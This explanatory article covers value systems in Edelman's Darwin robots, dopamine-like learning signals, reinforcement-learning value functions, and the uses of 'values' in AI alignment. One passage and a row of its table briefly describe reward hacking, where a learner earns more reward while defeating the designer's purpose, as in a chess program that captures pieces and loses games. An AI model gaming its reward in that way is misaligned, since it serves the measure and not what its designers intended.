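# Value systems in brain-inspired and developmental robots, and values in AI alignment

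## Two meanings of "value" and the concepts they rest on

In robots modeled on animal brains, a value system is a circuit that responds when something important happens and so changes how much the robot learns from that moment. The circuit need not represent any goal. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and his colleagues built such circuits from the late 1980s, and other roboticists later built their own. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people want or as they should, use "values" to mean what a machine's choices serve or ought to serve. Values in this sense need not correspond to any particular circuit.

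Edelman's robot Darwin VII illustrates these definitions. It roams a walled floor strewn with metal cubes. When a cube enters its gripper, the gripper closes and measures how well the metal conducts electricity. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) calls this reading "taste". Cubes with stripes on top conduct well and cubes with blobs conduct poorly. High conductance triggers a built-in response of approaching and gripping, and low conductance triggers a built-in retreat. After about ten encounters with cubes of both kinds, the robot approaches striped cubes and backs away from blobbed ones on sight, before tasting them. Edelman says that the choice to make stripes taste good was arbitrary, and that in some experiments his group switched the tastes and the robots relearned.

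"Value" here could mean the burst of activity when the robot tastes a cube, the plus or minus that an engineer attaches to the taste, or what the sight of stripes predicts. An observer might use it for the ranking of stripes above blobs that the robot's behavior displays, and somebody from outside robotics might use it to ask whether conductive steel is worth collecting at all. Writers have used the word in all of these senses, and telling them apart takes some vocabulary from neuroscience, machine learning and economics.

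### Connections, plasticity and the value signal

Darwin VII's brain is a computer simulation of some 20,000 units, each representing the average activity of about a hundred neurons. If unit *j* has activity *s<sub>j</sub>* (between 0 and 1) and the connection from *j* to *i* has strength *c<sub>ij</sub>*, then *j* adds *c<sub>ij</sub>s<sub>j</sub>* to the input of *i*. Some connections, including those from the taste sensors to the motor areas, have fixed strengths, which is why taste triggers movement from the start. Others are plastic, meaning their strengths change with experience. The connections from the higher visual area to the motor areas are plastic and at first too weak to trigger movement. They are among the connections that change when the robot learns to approach stripes.

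In the supplement to his paper Edelman gives two rules for such change. Under the first, value-independent plasticity, the change depends only on how active the connected units are. Under value-dependent plasticity, the rule for Darwin VII multiplies the change by a further number, *V*, that comes from the value system:

$$\Delta c_{ij} = V \times (\text{change from local activity, less a slow decay toward the starting strength})$$

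*V* is the value signal. It rises briefly after the robot tastes something, so whatever the robot was seeing and doing around then changes its connections more than crossing the floor without tasting anything does.

The biological model for this is neuromodulation, chemical signaling that alters how neurons respond and learn. Neuromodulators such as dopamine reach broad areas of the brain and have longer-lasting effects than ordinary nerve signals, which pass from one cell to particular others. Edelman compares the robot's value area to such a system because the area's units all respond together and their output spreads over many pathways. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, a later guide to building robots of this kind, describes neuromodulators as the brain's value systems.

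Good and bad tastes both excite the same small value area, and *V* rises after either. Separate fixed connections distinguish good from bad, running from one set of taste sensors to the motor area for approach and from another set to the motor area for retreat. So *V* by itself is closest to a measure of salience, meaning how important an event is for learning, whether the event is good or bad. Edelman says that the value system signals salience, but in the same sentence he says that it leads to "rewarding or aversive responses", so a reader could easily conclude that the signal itself is positive or negative.

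Researchers who study human brains have had to separate value from salience. In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation*, participants rated how pleasant they found a cue, with 5 as the neutral point. The researchers used the rating as the measure of value and its squared distance from 5 as the measure of salience. Cues rated 8 and 2 therefore differ greatly in value but have the same salience, 9. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes an experiment in which Litt, Rangel and colleagues showed people pictures of food and asked whether they would eat it. Some brain areas, including the insula, responded strongly to both the most liked and the most disliked items, while activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex followed liking. The ventral striatum showed some of both patterns, so a single brain area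 can reflect both value and salience.

### Reward and the prediction of reward

Reward has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in ordinary speech. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the reward is a single number the program receives after each action. The learning rule uses this number to make the preceding behavior more or less likely. If an engineer rebuilt the block-gripping robot this way, the reward might be +1 for high conductance, −1 for low and 0 the rest of the time, so unlike *V* it would have a sign.

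*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, proposes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a number called the reward. The chapter also treats the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Edelman's diagrams instead put the value system inside the simulated brain, as another area with connections running in and out.

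An action can pay off much later, so a learner needs some way of adding up rewards over time. The usual one is the discounted return, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-1} r_{t+k}$$

Here *r<sub>t+k</sub>* is the reward that arrives *k* steps after time *t*, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0 only the next reward matters. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away adds 0.9² = 0.81. The value function *v(s)* is the return that the agent can expect, on average, from situation *s* if it goes on behaving in a given way:

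$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-1} r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

This is the technical sense of "value" in reinforcement learning. The value of seeing stripes is a prediction of taste, which an untrained robot doesn't have yet.

Learners can build such forecasts from their own mistakes. The temporal-difference error is the gap between one prediction and the slightly better-informed one that follows it:

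$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

On the rebuilt robot's first day, every prediction is 0. The robot sees stripes, grips on the next step, receives +1, and the trial ends. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the learning rule adds half the error to the old prediction, stripes now have a value of 0.5. The error is 0.5 on the next trial and 0.25 on the one after, and it approaches 0 as the prediction approaches 1. At that point the good taste still gives +1, but the robot has nothing left to learn from it. If the engineer then makes striped cubes conduct poorly, the first bad taste gives an error of −1 − 1 = −2, and the prediction starts to fall.

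Dopamine cells appear to do something similar. Hollerman and Schultz, in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998), start from the finding that unpredicted rewards excite these cells more strongly than predicted ones. Schultz, Dayan and Montague had concluded, in *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997), that the cells' changing output "apparently" signals errors in the prediction of events that are both salient and rewarding. Because this description combines salience, reward and prediction error, a roboticist who models a value system on dopamine can base the design on any of the three.

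### Preference, utility and moral value

Economists infer a person's preferences from their choices. If someone picks A over B, economists infer that the person prefers A. If the person's preferences are consistent enough, a utility function can summarize them by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. No such function exists for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent in the standard theory chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

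A utility function can describe an agent that has no utility function inside it. An observer could predict the trained Darwin VII's movements quite well by assigning 1 to stripes and 0 to blobs (or 7 and 3, since only the order matters for simple choices), even though no unit in the simulation stores this ranking. A reward, by contrast, has to reach the learner and change it. Neuroeconomists, who study choice by recording from the brain, make a stronger claim than the observer does. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the view that people actually compute a single number for how good or bad each option is, and compare food, money and leisure on that one scale.

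Moral value concerns what is right or worth caring about, and people appeal to it when they criticize preferences, including their own. Psychologists study a related notion. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (Brosch and Sander, 2013) contrasts economic value, the reward a person expects from an option, with core values, which are lasting beliefs about what is desirable in life, such as benevolence or security. Measuring a person's core values does not settle whether the person is right to hold them. Brosch and Sander report that researchers had studied economic value and core values largely separately. In their own experiment, people rated how important behaviors such as "correcting injustice" were to them, and how much they liked activities such as "eating an apple". The activities engaged the brain's familiar valuation network, while the behaviors drew more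 on the medial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum. Brosch and Sander asked for replication, since they knew of no other imaging study that linked core values to the medial prefrontal cortex. They also cite experiments in which giving to charity activated the same reward regions as receiving money, and they suspect that core values help to set economic ones.

Alignment researchers often don't say which of these they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and only 9% treated principles as the basis. The looseness is real, but the figures are less reliable than they look. Pairs of annotators agreed about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value. The search also started from four papers that were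 all about training models on human feedback, which would tend to produce a sample focused on preferences.

### Five things the word has named

The table sets out the five senses, with the block-gripping robot as the example and one way in which each can go wrong.

| Sense of "value" | In the example | What would make it mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| A salience signal | The burst of activity after any taste, good or bad | It occurs at events that should change nothing, or fails to occur at events the machine needs to learn from. |
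| A reward | +1 for high conductance, −1 for low | The learner can earn more of it while defeating the designer's purpose. |
| A prediction of reward | The number that the sight of stripes comes to carry | The rewards that follow differ, on average, from the number. |
| A ranking of outcomes | Striped cubes above cubes with blobs | The agent whose preferences it is supposed to represent chooses against it. |
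| What is worth wanting | Whether conductive steel is worth collecting | The thing isn't worth wanting, however many people want it. |

A system can be wrong in one row and perfectly accurate in another. In their textbook chapter, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them and lose the game. Such a program could predict its captures perfectly, but the reward would be wrong, and only someone who knew that the goal was to win could identify the mistake. The last row is the hardest to check because people disagree about what is worth wanting and about what would settle the disagreement.

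Authors switch between the meanings in these rows with little warning. Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013), in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, first say that value systems signal the salience of cues, which is the meaning in the first row. Two sentences later, they describe a value system as a built-in premise about which things help or harm the agent, which is a different meaning. Sutton and Barto, in a set of lecture slides titled *Reinforcement Learning*, use "value systems" for the learned predictions in the third row and describe them as "hedonism with foresight". On the alignment side, LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, defines the "values" of an artificial system as its objective functions, the quantities that its training or its choices optimize, and asks how to align those with the values of humanity. His question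 uses the word in two rows' senses, and he puts it in quotation marks when it refers to the machine.

### The two communities

Edelman's group at the Neurosciences Institute in California built robots that sorted blocks, to test theories of the nervous system in a body that had to cope with a real environment. Developmental robotics grew up alongside this work. Researchers in that field study how a machine with a body can keep acquiring new skills over a lifetime without a fixed list of tasks, and they needed a way for the machine to select which experiences to learn from. Work on values in AI alignment began around 2000 with Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on Friendly AI, the project of designing a machine far more capable than people that would still be good for them. The worry was that people would build a machine nobody could correct. In the 2010s, machine-learning researchers took up related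 problems under the name of value alignment, and they now work mostly on language models. The vocabularies of robotics and alignment overlap in places. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) surveys the value systems of robots and models them with utility functions, which much alignment research also uses to model human preferences.

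## Edelman's robots: value as an inborn signal that selects circuits

Edelman studied the immune system before he turned to the brain, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for his work on antibodies. Immunologists had learned that the body makes a huge variety of antibody-producing cells before it encounters a virus, and that the cells whose antibodies happen to fit the virus then multiply. Edelman thought that brains work in a similar way. They first produce a great variety of circuits, and experience then favors the useful ones. He proposed this theory, called neuronal group selection, in 1978.

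Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, gives two reasons for the theory. First, brains of the same species differ so much in their fine wiring that no engineer would accept such variation in a machine that had to work reliably, yet the animals still develop the behavior typical of their species. Second, the world does not come to a newborn animal already divided into objects and events, so the animal has to inherit or create the criteria for dividing it. Edelman concludes that the brain can't be a kind of computer that takes in information and follows instructions, because neither the wiring nor the meaning of the signals is fixed enough.

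In Edelman's alternative, genes only loosely control how cells divide, migrate, stick to one another and die as the brain develops before birth, so each region ends up with a large stock of slightly different circuits. He calls these circuits neuronal groups, and each consists of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Experience then strengthens some connections and weakens others, so that groups whose responses accompanied adaptive behavior respond more readily the next time. Groups in different regions also exchange signals along many parallel connections, a process he calls reentry. Reentry keeps the brain's maps of an object's color and movement coordinated without a central area that controls them.

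Edelman claims that experience selects groups of neurons, not single neurons, and says the theory should be abandoned if such groups don't exist. His evidence includes recordings from the visual cortex of cats, where neighboring neurons fired in step, about 40 times a second, for as long as a moving bar was in view. The robots can't do much to test this claim. Each unit in Darwin VII represents about a hundred neurons, so the model assumes something like a group from the start. The robots are more useful for studying what selects the groups.

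### Why a selecting brain needs inborn values

Selection requires something that makes some variants spread and others fade. In evolution this is reproduction, and in the immune system it is the fit between antibody and virus. Brain circuits do not reproduce, and a young animal has no teacher to point out which of its movements were right. Something inside the animal must therefore register that a movement turned out well, before the animal has learned anything. If the animal had to learn this criterion, it would need another criterion to select what to learn.

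Edelman concludes that evolution supplies the criteria, which he calls "values". They are structures in the body and brain that respond to how useful an action was, without needing earlier experience. In *The idea of value*, a 2005 interview published by Web of Stories, he said that no selection can occur within an individual's lifetime unless the individual has inherited value. He counted about six such systems in the human brain. One is the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells that releases noradrenaline "all over your brain through a leaky hose". Another releases dopamine when a person is working for a reward. Edelman introduced the topic as very important "philosophically speaking or morally speaking", but said he didn't know how to put it and moved on to anatomy.

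In his 1993 review, Edelman states that "values are arbitrary". He explains that the values in any one version of Darwin III, his simulated organism, are specific, but that they correspond to various inherited traits that could contribute to an animal's fitness. Some values would still serve an animal better than others, since an animal born with a liking for the taste of poison would leave few descendants. The theory requires some inborn values but leaves open which ones. A robot has no ancestors, so its engineer chooses its values, and the theory gives no reason to make stripes taste good rather than blobs. Edelman did not say which values a machine ought to have, and his theory does not provide an answer.

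He also writes that "while categorization depends on value, it is not explicitly specified by it." For example, a value might favor whatever behavior brings light to the middle of the eye, but it contains no description of the things that reflect the light. The animal's categories form as it moves about and its circuits change, and two animals with the same values can end up with different circuits for recognizing the same object.

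Edelman's group built models to check whether his theory was still consistent once someone had to specify every part. He told Web of Stories that nobody can prove a scientific theory, but that the models had at least shown this one to be self-consistent. A working model shows that selection guided by value can produce some behavior, but it doesn't show whether animals produce the behavior that way.

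### Darwin III and "seeing is better than not seeing"

Darwin III was simulated entirely on a supercomputer. It had one movable eye and an arm with four joints, and it could sense touch at the tip of the arm and how the joints were bent. It stayed in one place while simulated objects of different shapes moved across its view. A random number generator chose and moved the objects, and a separate one drove the initial activity of the nervous system. The group programmed Darwin III's body and anatomy, which Edelman compares to the products of evolution, and left its behavior to develop.

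Edelman gives "seeing is better than not seeing" as an example of a low-level value. The group translated this into a rule that strengthens recently active connections when the center of the retina is strongly stimulated. At first the eye moves at random, and occasionally a movement brings an object into the center of view. The value network detects the strong response of the central retina, and the recently active connections grow stronger. Some of them helped produce the movement, and others were active by coincidence. The coincidental ones vary from one occasion to the next, but the connections that link an object at the upper left to a movement up and to the left are repeatedly active just before such an object reaches the center of view, so they gain the most. With enough experience, the eye turns toward objects and follows them.

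Darwin III's value network needs very little built-in knowledge, because it only has to detect light in the middle of the retina. Edelman stresses that a simple anatomical structure can do this without any specification of how the eye should move, and that no outside observer supplies a measure of error. An engineer training the eye in the usual way would measure how far each movement missed the object and feed that error back into the network. Darwin III's connections need some lasting trace of their own activity, because the movement is over by the time the light reaches the center.

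The arm was a harder case, since an arm with several joints can reach the same point in many ways. Edelman calls this Bernstein's problem, after the physiologist who posed it. A control program would need extra constraints to choose among the possible movements. In Darwin III, the arm began with varied movements, and selection acted on those. The tip of the arm set off in many directions before training and headed for the target area afterward.

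The group also tested whether Darwin III could sort objects. They gave it eight trials with each of 55 different objects and recorded how often it responded by flailing its arm. Its responses separated objects that were both striped and bumpy from those that were smooth or had no stripes, although no one had programmed it to make this division.

No two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, because both their starting activity and their experiences were random, but with value networks their behavior drifted in the same general directions. When the group removed those networks, the automata showed "no convergent behavior".

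Edelman writes that the group expected this result, and it is hard to see how it could have come out otherwise. The rule strengthens connections when the value network responds, so without the network nothing triggers the strengthening. The experiment confirms that the value networks, rather than some overlooked feature of the anatomy, steered the learning in this model. Edelman has to rely on his general argument for the larger claim that every brain that learns by selection needs inborn values.

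He acknowledges another weakness. His group designed both the nervous system and the simulated world, so they could have built the answer into the two together without noticing. For example, a network designed by people who know that the test objects will have stripes and bumps may be well prepared for those features. The simulated world was also too simple for the group to readily compare Darwin III with laboratory animals.

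### Darwin IV and the cut value circuits

The next model, Darwin IV, addressed these problems by replacing the simulated world with a real one. Its nervous system still ran on a supercomputer, but it controlled NOMAD, a wheeled device about a meter tall with a camera and a "snout" attached to an electromagnet. The two communicated by radio. NOMAD had built-in reflexes and could also use its senses to guide its movement. Value-dependent changes in the simulated brain combined these reflexes and movements into longer sequences of behavior.

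With training, Darwin IV learned to track a light moving along a random path, and to approach colored blocks and bring them to a home position. Its snout could detect whether a block conducted electricity, and contact with blocks sent value signals into the simulated brain. After a series of contacts, Darwin IV sorted the blocks by how much light they reflected, wherever the group had placed them. Edelman reports that this behavior did not occur when the group cut or interfered with the value circuits.

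The result extends the finding from Darwin III to a physical machine, where floors, lighting and camera images are less regular than in a simulation. With the value circuits cut, contact with a block no longer had its usual effect on the connections that were supposed to learn from it. But as with Darwin III, cutting the circuits cannot show whether the value signal has to coincide with important events. A more demanding experiment would leave the circuits intact and make them respond just as often but at random moments. If the robot still learned to sort, the signal's timing would not matter, which would undermine Edelman's account. His review describes no such experiment. Later critics, including Julie Rutkowska, Marieke Rohde and Ezequiel Di Paolo, went further and questioned whether a separate value module could judge an agent's behavior at all.

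The group continued to use value in other models during the 1990s. The Neurosciences Institute's publication list includes a 1995 paper on classical conditioning in a physical device, a 1997 paper on how value-dependent learning could align the maps of sound and sight in a barn owl's brain, and work from the same year on a robot that imitated how owls orient themselves.

### The path from taste to learning in Darwin VII

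Darwin VII, the robot that tastes metal blocks, is the best case for seeing exactly what a value signal does, because Edelman published its equations. In *Machine Psychology*, Krichmar and Edelman (2002) explain that they wanted such a device because nobody can observe every level of control in a living animal at once, from molecular events to movement. In a robot with a simulated brain, researchers can record every unit and connection while it behaves.

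The robot's camera produces a 64-by-64-pixel image. One set of units responds to blobs, another to short horizontal lines and a third to short vertical lines. Their signals pass through plastic connections to a higher visual area of 784 units, which the group modeled on the inferotemporal cortex, a region that, in animals, responds differently to different kinds of object. When the robot's flashlight falls on a block, the block emits a tone of 3.9 kHz if it is good-tasting and 3.3 kHz if it is bad-tasting. A simulated auditory area receives the sound.

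Once a block is in the gripper, fixed connections carry its taste signal to the motor area for either approach or retreat and excite it. Each motor area has 18 units, and the robot acts when one area's activity exceeds the other's by more than 0.3. The value area, which Edelman labels *S*, responds to both tastes. It has only four units, but its output spreads across the visual, auditory and motor areas.

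When the robot picks up a striped block for the first time, the stripes are still in view and activate a particular pattern of units in the higher visual area, but the connections from these units to the motor areas are too weak to have any effect. The good taste excites *S* and, through the fixed connections, the approach area. The units that respond to stripes and those that trigger approach are now active together while the value signal is rising, so the connections between them grow stronger. After several such blocks, the sight of stripes is enough to trigger approach. With blobs, the same process strengthens the connections from sight to retreat. The visual and auditory areas also have plastic connections to *S*, so a block can come to excite the value area before the robot tastes it, which makes acquired value possible.

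### The value signal over nine cycles

The simulation runs in cycles of about 200 milliseconds. When *S* becomes active, a counter *d* starts at 1 and goes up by one each cycle until it reaches 9. The value signal at each step is

$$V(d) = 1 + f(d)\,\frac{S + V(d-1)\,(d-1)}{d}$$

Here *S* is the average activity of the value area, between 0 and 1, and *f(d)* is a fixed curve that starts low, reaches 1 at the fifth and sixth cycles, and falls again. Edelman says the curve delays the onset of the signal and spreads it over time. If *S* stays at 0.5, the first cycle gives 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05. The second gives 1 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.05) / 2, or about 1.08. Later cycles are calculated the same way.

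| Cycle *d* | *f(d)* | *V(d)* with *S* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 3.17 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 2.95 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.16 |

The signal peaks near 3.2 a little more than a second after *S* becomes active, and it is almost back to 1 by the end of the ninth cycle. A brief taste thus speeds up learning for about a second, starting after a short delay.

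In this formula, the strength of the signal barely depends on how active *S* is. If *S* fell silent right after starting the counter, *V* would still reach about 2.9, and if *S* stayed at its maximum of 1, *V* would reach only about 3.4. On these numbers, the value area works much like a switch that starts a pulse of nearly fixed size. Most of the rise comes from the previous value of *V*, which the formula feeds back in at every step.

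This may not be what the designers intended. The fraction has the form of a running average, in which the old average counts *d* − 1 times and the new reading once. If the formula averaged *S* alone, *V* would peak at 1.5 in the worked example and stay at 1 whenever *S* was inactive. That design would be more natural, but the supplement gives a different equation.

### The learning rule and a missing term

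Written out in full, the rule for value-dependent plasticity is

$$\Delta c_{ij}(t+1) = V(t)\left[\eta\, s_i(t)\,\mathrm{BCM}(s_i) - \varepsilon\,\big(c_{ij}(t) - c_{ij}(0)\big)\right]$$

As before, *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of the receiving unit. The constant η sets the speed of learning, and ε sets how fast the connection decays toward its starting strength *c<sub>ij</sub>*(0).

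BCM stands for Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, who published a rule of this type in 1982. The rule's output is negative when the receiving unit's activity is below a threshold and positive when it is above. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule weakens the incoming connections of a unit at 0.3 and strengthens those of a unit at 0.8. In every cycle, the threshold also moves a quarter of the way toward the square of the unit's current activity, so it approaches 0.64 for a unit that stays at 0.8. Units that are often active therefore need more activity before their connections strengthen.

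*V* multiplies everything inside the brackets. At its peak, *V* makes any strengthening or weakening of the connection between two units about 3.2 times as large as it would be with *V* at 1. It also multiplies the decay, so a taste speeds up the loss of strength that earlier learning added.

However, the rule omits the activity of the sending unit, *s<sub>j</sub>*. Edelman introduces the rule by saying that the change depends on the activity of both units, and his rule for value-independent plasticity includes *s<sub>j</sub>*. Without it, every plastic connection into a given approach unit would change by the same amount, whether it came from a unit that responds to stripes or from one that responds to blobs, so the robot would have almost no basis for approaching one pattern and avoiding the other. Since the robot did learn to do this, the program almost certainly included the term and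 the supplement omits it by mistake. Edelman also says in that introduction that the value system contributes a "temporal difference", which is true of Darwin X, a later robot that the supplement also covers, but not of the *V* in Darwin VII's rule.

With the term restored, the rule looks less distinctive than Edelman's theory might suggest. Edelman contrasts selection with connectionist models, in which single connections between neurons store information. Darwin VII's rule adjusts connections one by one according to a formula, as those models do. Darwin VII is more distinctive in starting with a random variety of circuits and in using no outside measure of error.

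### What the seven robots learned

The group trained seven "subjects" that shared the same physical device and overall anatomy, but each had its own randomly generated fine wiring and its own history of encounters. At first the subjects picked up good and bad blocks equally often. After ten presentations of each kind of block, more than 90% of their responses were correct.

All seven robots arrived at the same behavior, which supports the part of the theory about variation. If learning had depended on precise wiring, some of the randomly wired robots should have failed. Edelman adds that the pattern of activity for stripes in the higher visual area is unique to each robot's history, so an otherwise identical Darwin VII with different experiences would develop a different one. This fits his claim that value does not specify categories, since the seven had the same built-in tastes and value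 area but developed different internal patterns.

The task was easy, however. There were two kinds of block, each with its own pattern, tone and taste, so either sight or sound would have been enough to predict the taste. The experiment also tested only seven random versions of one design, which is little evidence about how other designs or other values would perform.

The 2007 article and its supplement also don't report what happens when Darwin VII loses its value area. The result would be worth knowing, because the equations suggest a different outcome from the one in Darwin III and IV. If *V* rests at 1 between tastes, as the formula implies, the connections remain plastic without any value signal. The taste of a striped block would still excite the approach area through fixed wiring while the stripes were in view, and the connection between the stripes and the approach area would still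 grow. The nine values in the table add up to about 16.7, compared with 9 if *V* had stayed at 1, so the value signal nearly doubles the learning that follows a taste. With only ten blocks of each kind, that could decide whether a robot reaches 90%, but a robot without the signal should still learn, only more slowly.

### Where good and bad come from

Since *f*, *S* and the previous *V* are never negative, *V* can't fall below 1, so it can't mark a taste as bad. Only the fixed connections from taste to movement do that. If an engineer swapped those connections, so that high conductance triggered retreat and low conductance triggered approach, *V* would rise and fall exactly as before, but the robot would learn to move away from stripes.

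This also explains how the robot learns to avoid blobs without any negative signal. When it tastes a bad block, the units of the retreat area are active, and the connections linking the sight of blobs to them grow stronger. If the approach units are silent at that moment, the learning part of the rule is zero for them, and their connections only decay toward their starting strength. The robot therefore learns to retreat from blobs without learning that approaching them was a mistake, and it retreats because it follows whichever motor area is clearly more active.

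Edelman's wording also mixes salience with reward elsewhere. He writes that after a taste, behavior should be "reinforced or weakened", and he told Web of Stories that evolution had selected the brain's value systems to give "rewards or punishments if you will". Other neuroroboticists define value similarly. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* recommends giving a robot a value system that amounts to a basic assumption about what is good and bad for its health and well-being. Darwin VII fits that description only if its "value system" includes the taste sensors and their fixed connections to the motor areas as well as area *S*. On its own, *S* determines when the robot learns most. The robot's preference for stripes comes from the engineers, who made the striped blocks conduct well and connected high conductance to approach.

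## Value systems that learn to predict: Friston, Sporns and Darwin X

The value signal in Darwin VII lasts less than two seconds, so it mainly helps the robot learn about what it was seeing and doing around the moment of tasting. But animals often have to do several things in a row before anything good happens. A rat that smells food behind a wall has to find a gap, squeeze through it and dig, and a value system that responds only to the taste of food gives no signal until the rat eats. Several years before Darwin VII, Edelman's group had worked on this problem by letting the value system learn as well. On this view, inborn value gets learning started and ties it to food, pain or whatever else evolution or an engineer has selected, but experience supplies many of the events that later trigger the system.

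Friston, Tononi and colleagues, including Edelman and Olaf Sporns, published *Value-dependent selection in the brain* in 1994. They use "innate value" for the value system's response to evolutionarily important cues. Their main claim, which they support with a computer simulation, is that initially neutral cues can acquire value if the value signal also changes the connections leading into the value system.

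### How a neutral cue comes to trigger the value system

A toy example, much simpler than any of the models, shows how this works. Suppose a value system receives a fixed input *u* from taste and plastic inputs from a light and a sound. Its activity is

$$S = u + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 when the light is on, *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 when the sound is playing, and both connections, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, start at 0. Whenever a cue is present, its connection grows by half of *S*.

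The light first comes on together with a good taste, so *S* is 1 and *w*<sub>1</sub> rises to 0.5. The light alone now produces an *S* of 0.5, which is acquired value. Then the sound plays while the light is on, without any taste. The light makes *S* 0.5, so *w*<sub>2</sub> rises to 0.25. The sound can now trigger the value system although it has never been paired with a taste. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and by repeating it an animal could in principle learn a long chain of actions from the end backward.

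The toy rule has a serious flaw. When the light came on without the taste, the light's own connection also grew, from 0.5 to 0.75, so the light gained value even though the taste it predicted did not follow.

Darwin VII's learning rules allow something similar. Once the sight of stripes excites the value area strongly enough, the visual and value areas are active together, and the connection between them can grow whether or not a taste follows. The moving threshold in the rule doesn't prevent this, because it settles below the activity of a steadily active unit. Only a slow decay, or a limit on the total strength of a unit's connections, holds the growth back. Inborn value can work as an anchor only if a cue loses value when the taste it predicted doesn't come.

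### The 1994 simulation

The simulated brain had to learn to foveate, which means turning the eye so that an object falls on the center of the retina. Wu, in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, an unreviewed preprint that builds on the model, lists six areas:

| Area | Its job in the model |
|---|---|
| Visual area | Responds to what the eye sees |
| Auditory area | Responds to sounds |
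| Superior colliculus | Moves the eye |
| Lateral hypothalamus | Produces the innate value signal |
| Central nucleus of the amygdala | Brings information about value together |
| Diffuse value system | Broadcasts the value signal, which modulates plasticity |

The innate signal travels from the hypothalamus through the amygdala to the diffuse value system. The value signal then changes the connections from the visual and auditory areas to the superior colliculus, so eye movements that accompanied the signal become more likely. The model adds a plastic connection from the visual area to the amygdala. As this connection strengthens, the sight of an object begins to excite the amygdala, and through it the value system, before the hypothalamus responds.

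Friston and colleagues compared learning with this connection intact and severed. According to Wu, the severed model still learned, because sights could still drive eye movements and the hypothalamus still supplied innate value. The intact model learned much more efficiently.

This comparison is better designed than those with Darwin III and Darwin IV, where the group disabled the value networks themselves and learning was therefore unlikely. Here the innate signal and the route from sight to movement stay in place, so the difference can be attributed to acquired value. But it also shows that a brain can manage without acquired value when the task is one simple movement.

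Second-order conditioning is a harder test. Friston and colleagues report that the model learned to discriminate between sounds without any direct positive reinforcement, and even with slight negative reinforcement. Innate value alone would not obviously produce this learning, since nothing innately good followed the sounds. The acquired value of one cue was apparently enough to train the response to another, even when innate value weakly opposed it. So even in this early model, an observer who knew only what the hypothalamus responded to could have predicted the behavior wrongly.

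Friston and colleagues also found that learning selectively increased the responses of the model's sensory units to valuable cues, which suggests that a value system can shape perception as well as action. They tracked how the value system's own responses changed during learning and how those responses transferred from one sense to another.

### Darwin V

*Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior* (Sporns, 2001) describes how Sporns, Almassy and Edelman put a modifiable value system into a mobile robot, Darwin V. Like the later Darwin VII, this robot learned to approach good-tasting stripes and reject bad-tasting blobs by sight. At first only taste triggered the value system, but the value signal also changed the connections from vision to the value system, so in time the sight of an object could trigger the signal directly.

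The group then added a sound that reliably came before a bad-tasting object appeared. Darwin V first learned to reject the object on sight, and later on hearing the sound alone. The toy example had the same chain from taste to sight to sound, but here it formed in a machine whose camera images the programmers did not control.

Disabling acquired value stopped the value signal from transferring to the things that came before a taste, which follows almost directly from the design. More surprisingly, the robot's learned avoidance of bad objects also faded quickly. This is probably because a robot that has learned to reject blobs stops tasting them. If only taste can trigger the value signal, nothing renews the connections that make the robot turn away. With acquired value, the sight of a blob triggers the signal each time and maintains the avoidance. Learned approach doesn't have this problem,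 because a robot that approaches stripes keeps tasting them.

This persistence is useful as long as the blobs taste bad. If somebody made them taste good, a robot that reliably backed away on sight could not detect the change, and its acquired value would keep supporting the false prediction that they taste bad.

The group compared value-dependent learning with formal reinforcement learning. Like the value signal, a temporal-difference error moves from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it, but it can be negative as well as positive.

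### A signal that can go below zero

Sporns continued this work with William Alexander in *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot* (2002). They modeled parts of the brain's dopamine and noradrenaline systems and used the model's output as a robot's value signal. As the robot learned about rewards, the model came to produce sustained (tonic) and brief (phasic) signals, which together represented predictions and prediction errors. If an expected reward was late or never arrived, the model produced a precisely timed negative signal.

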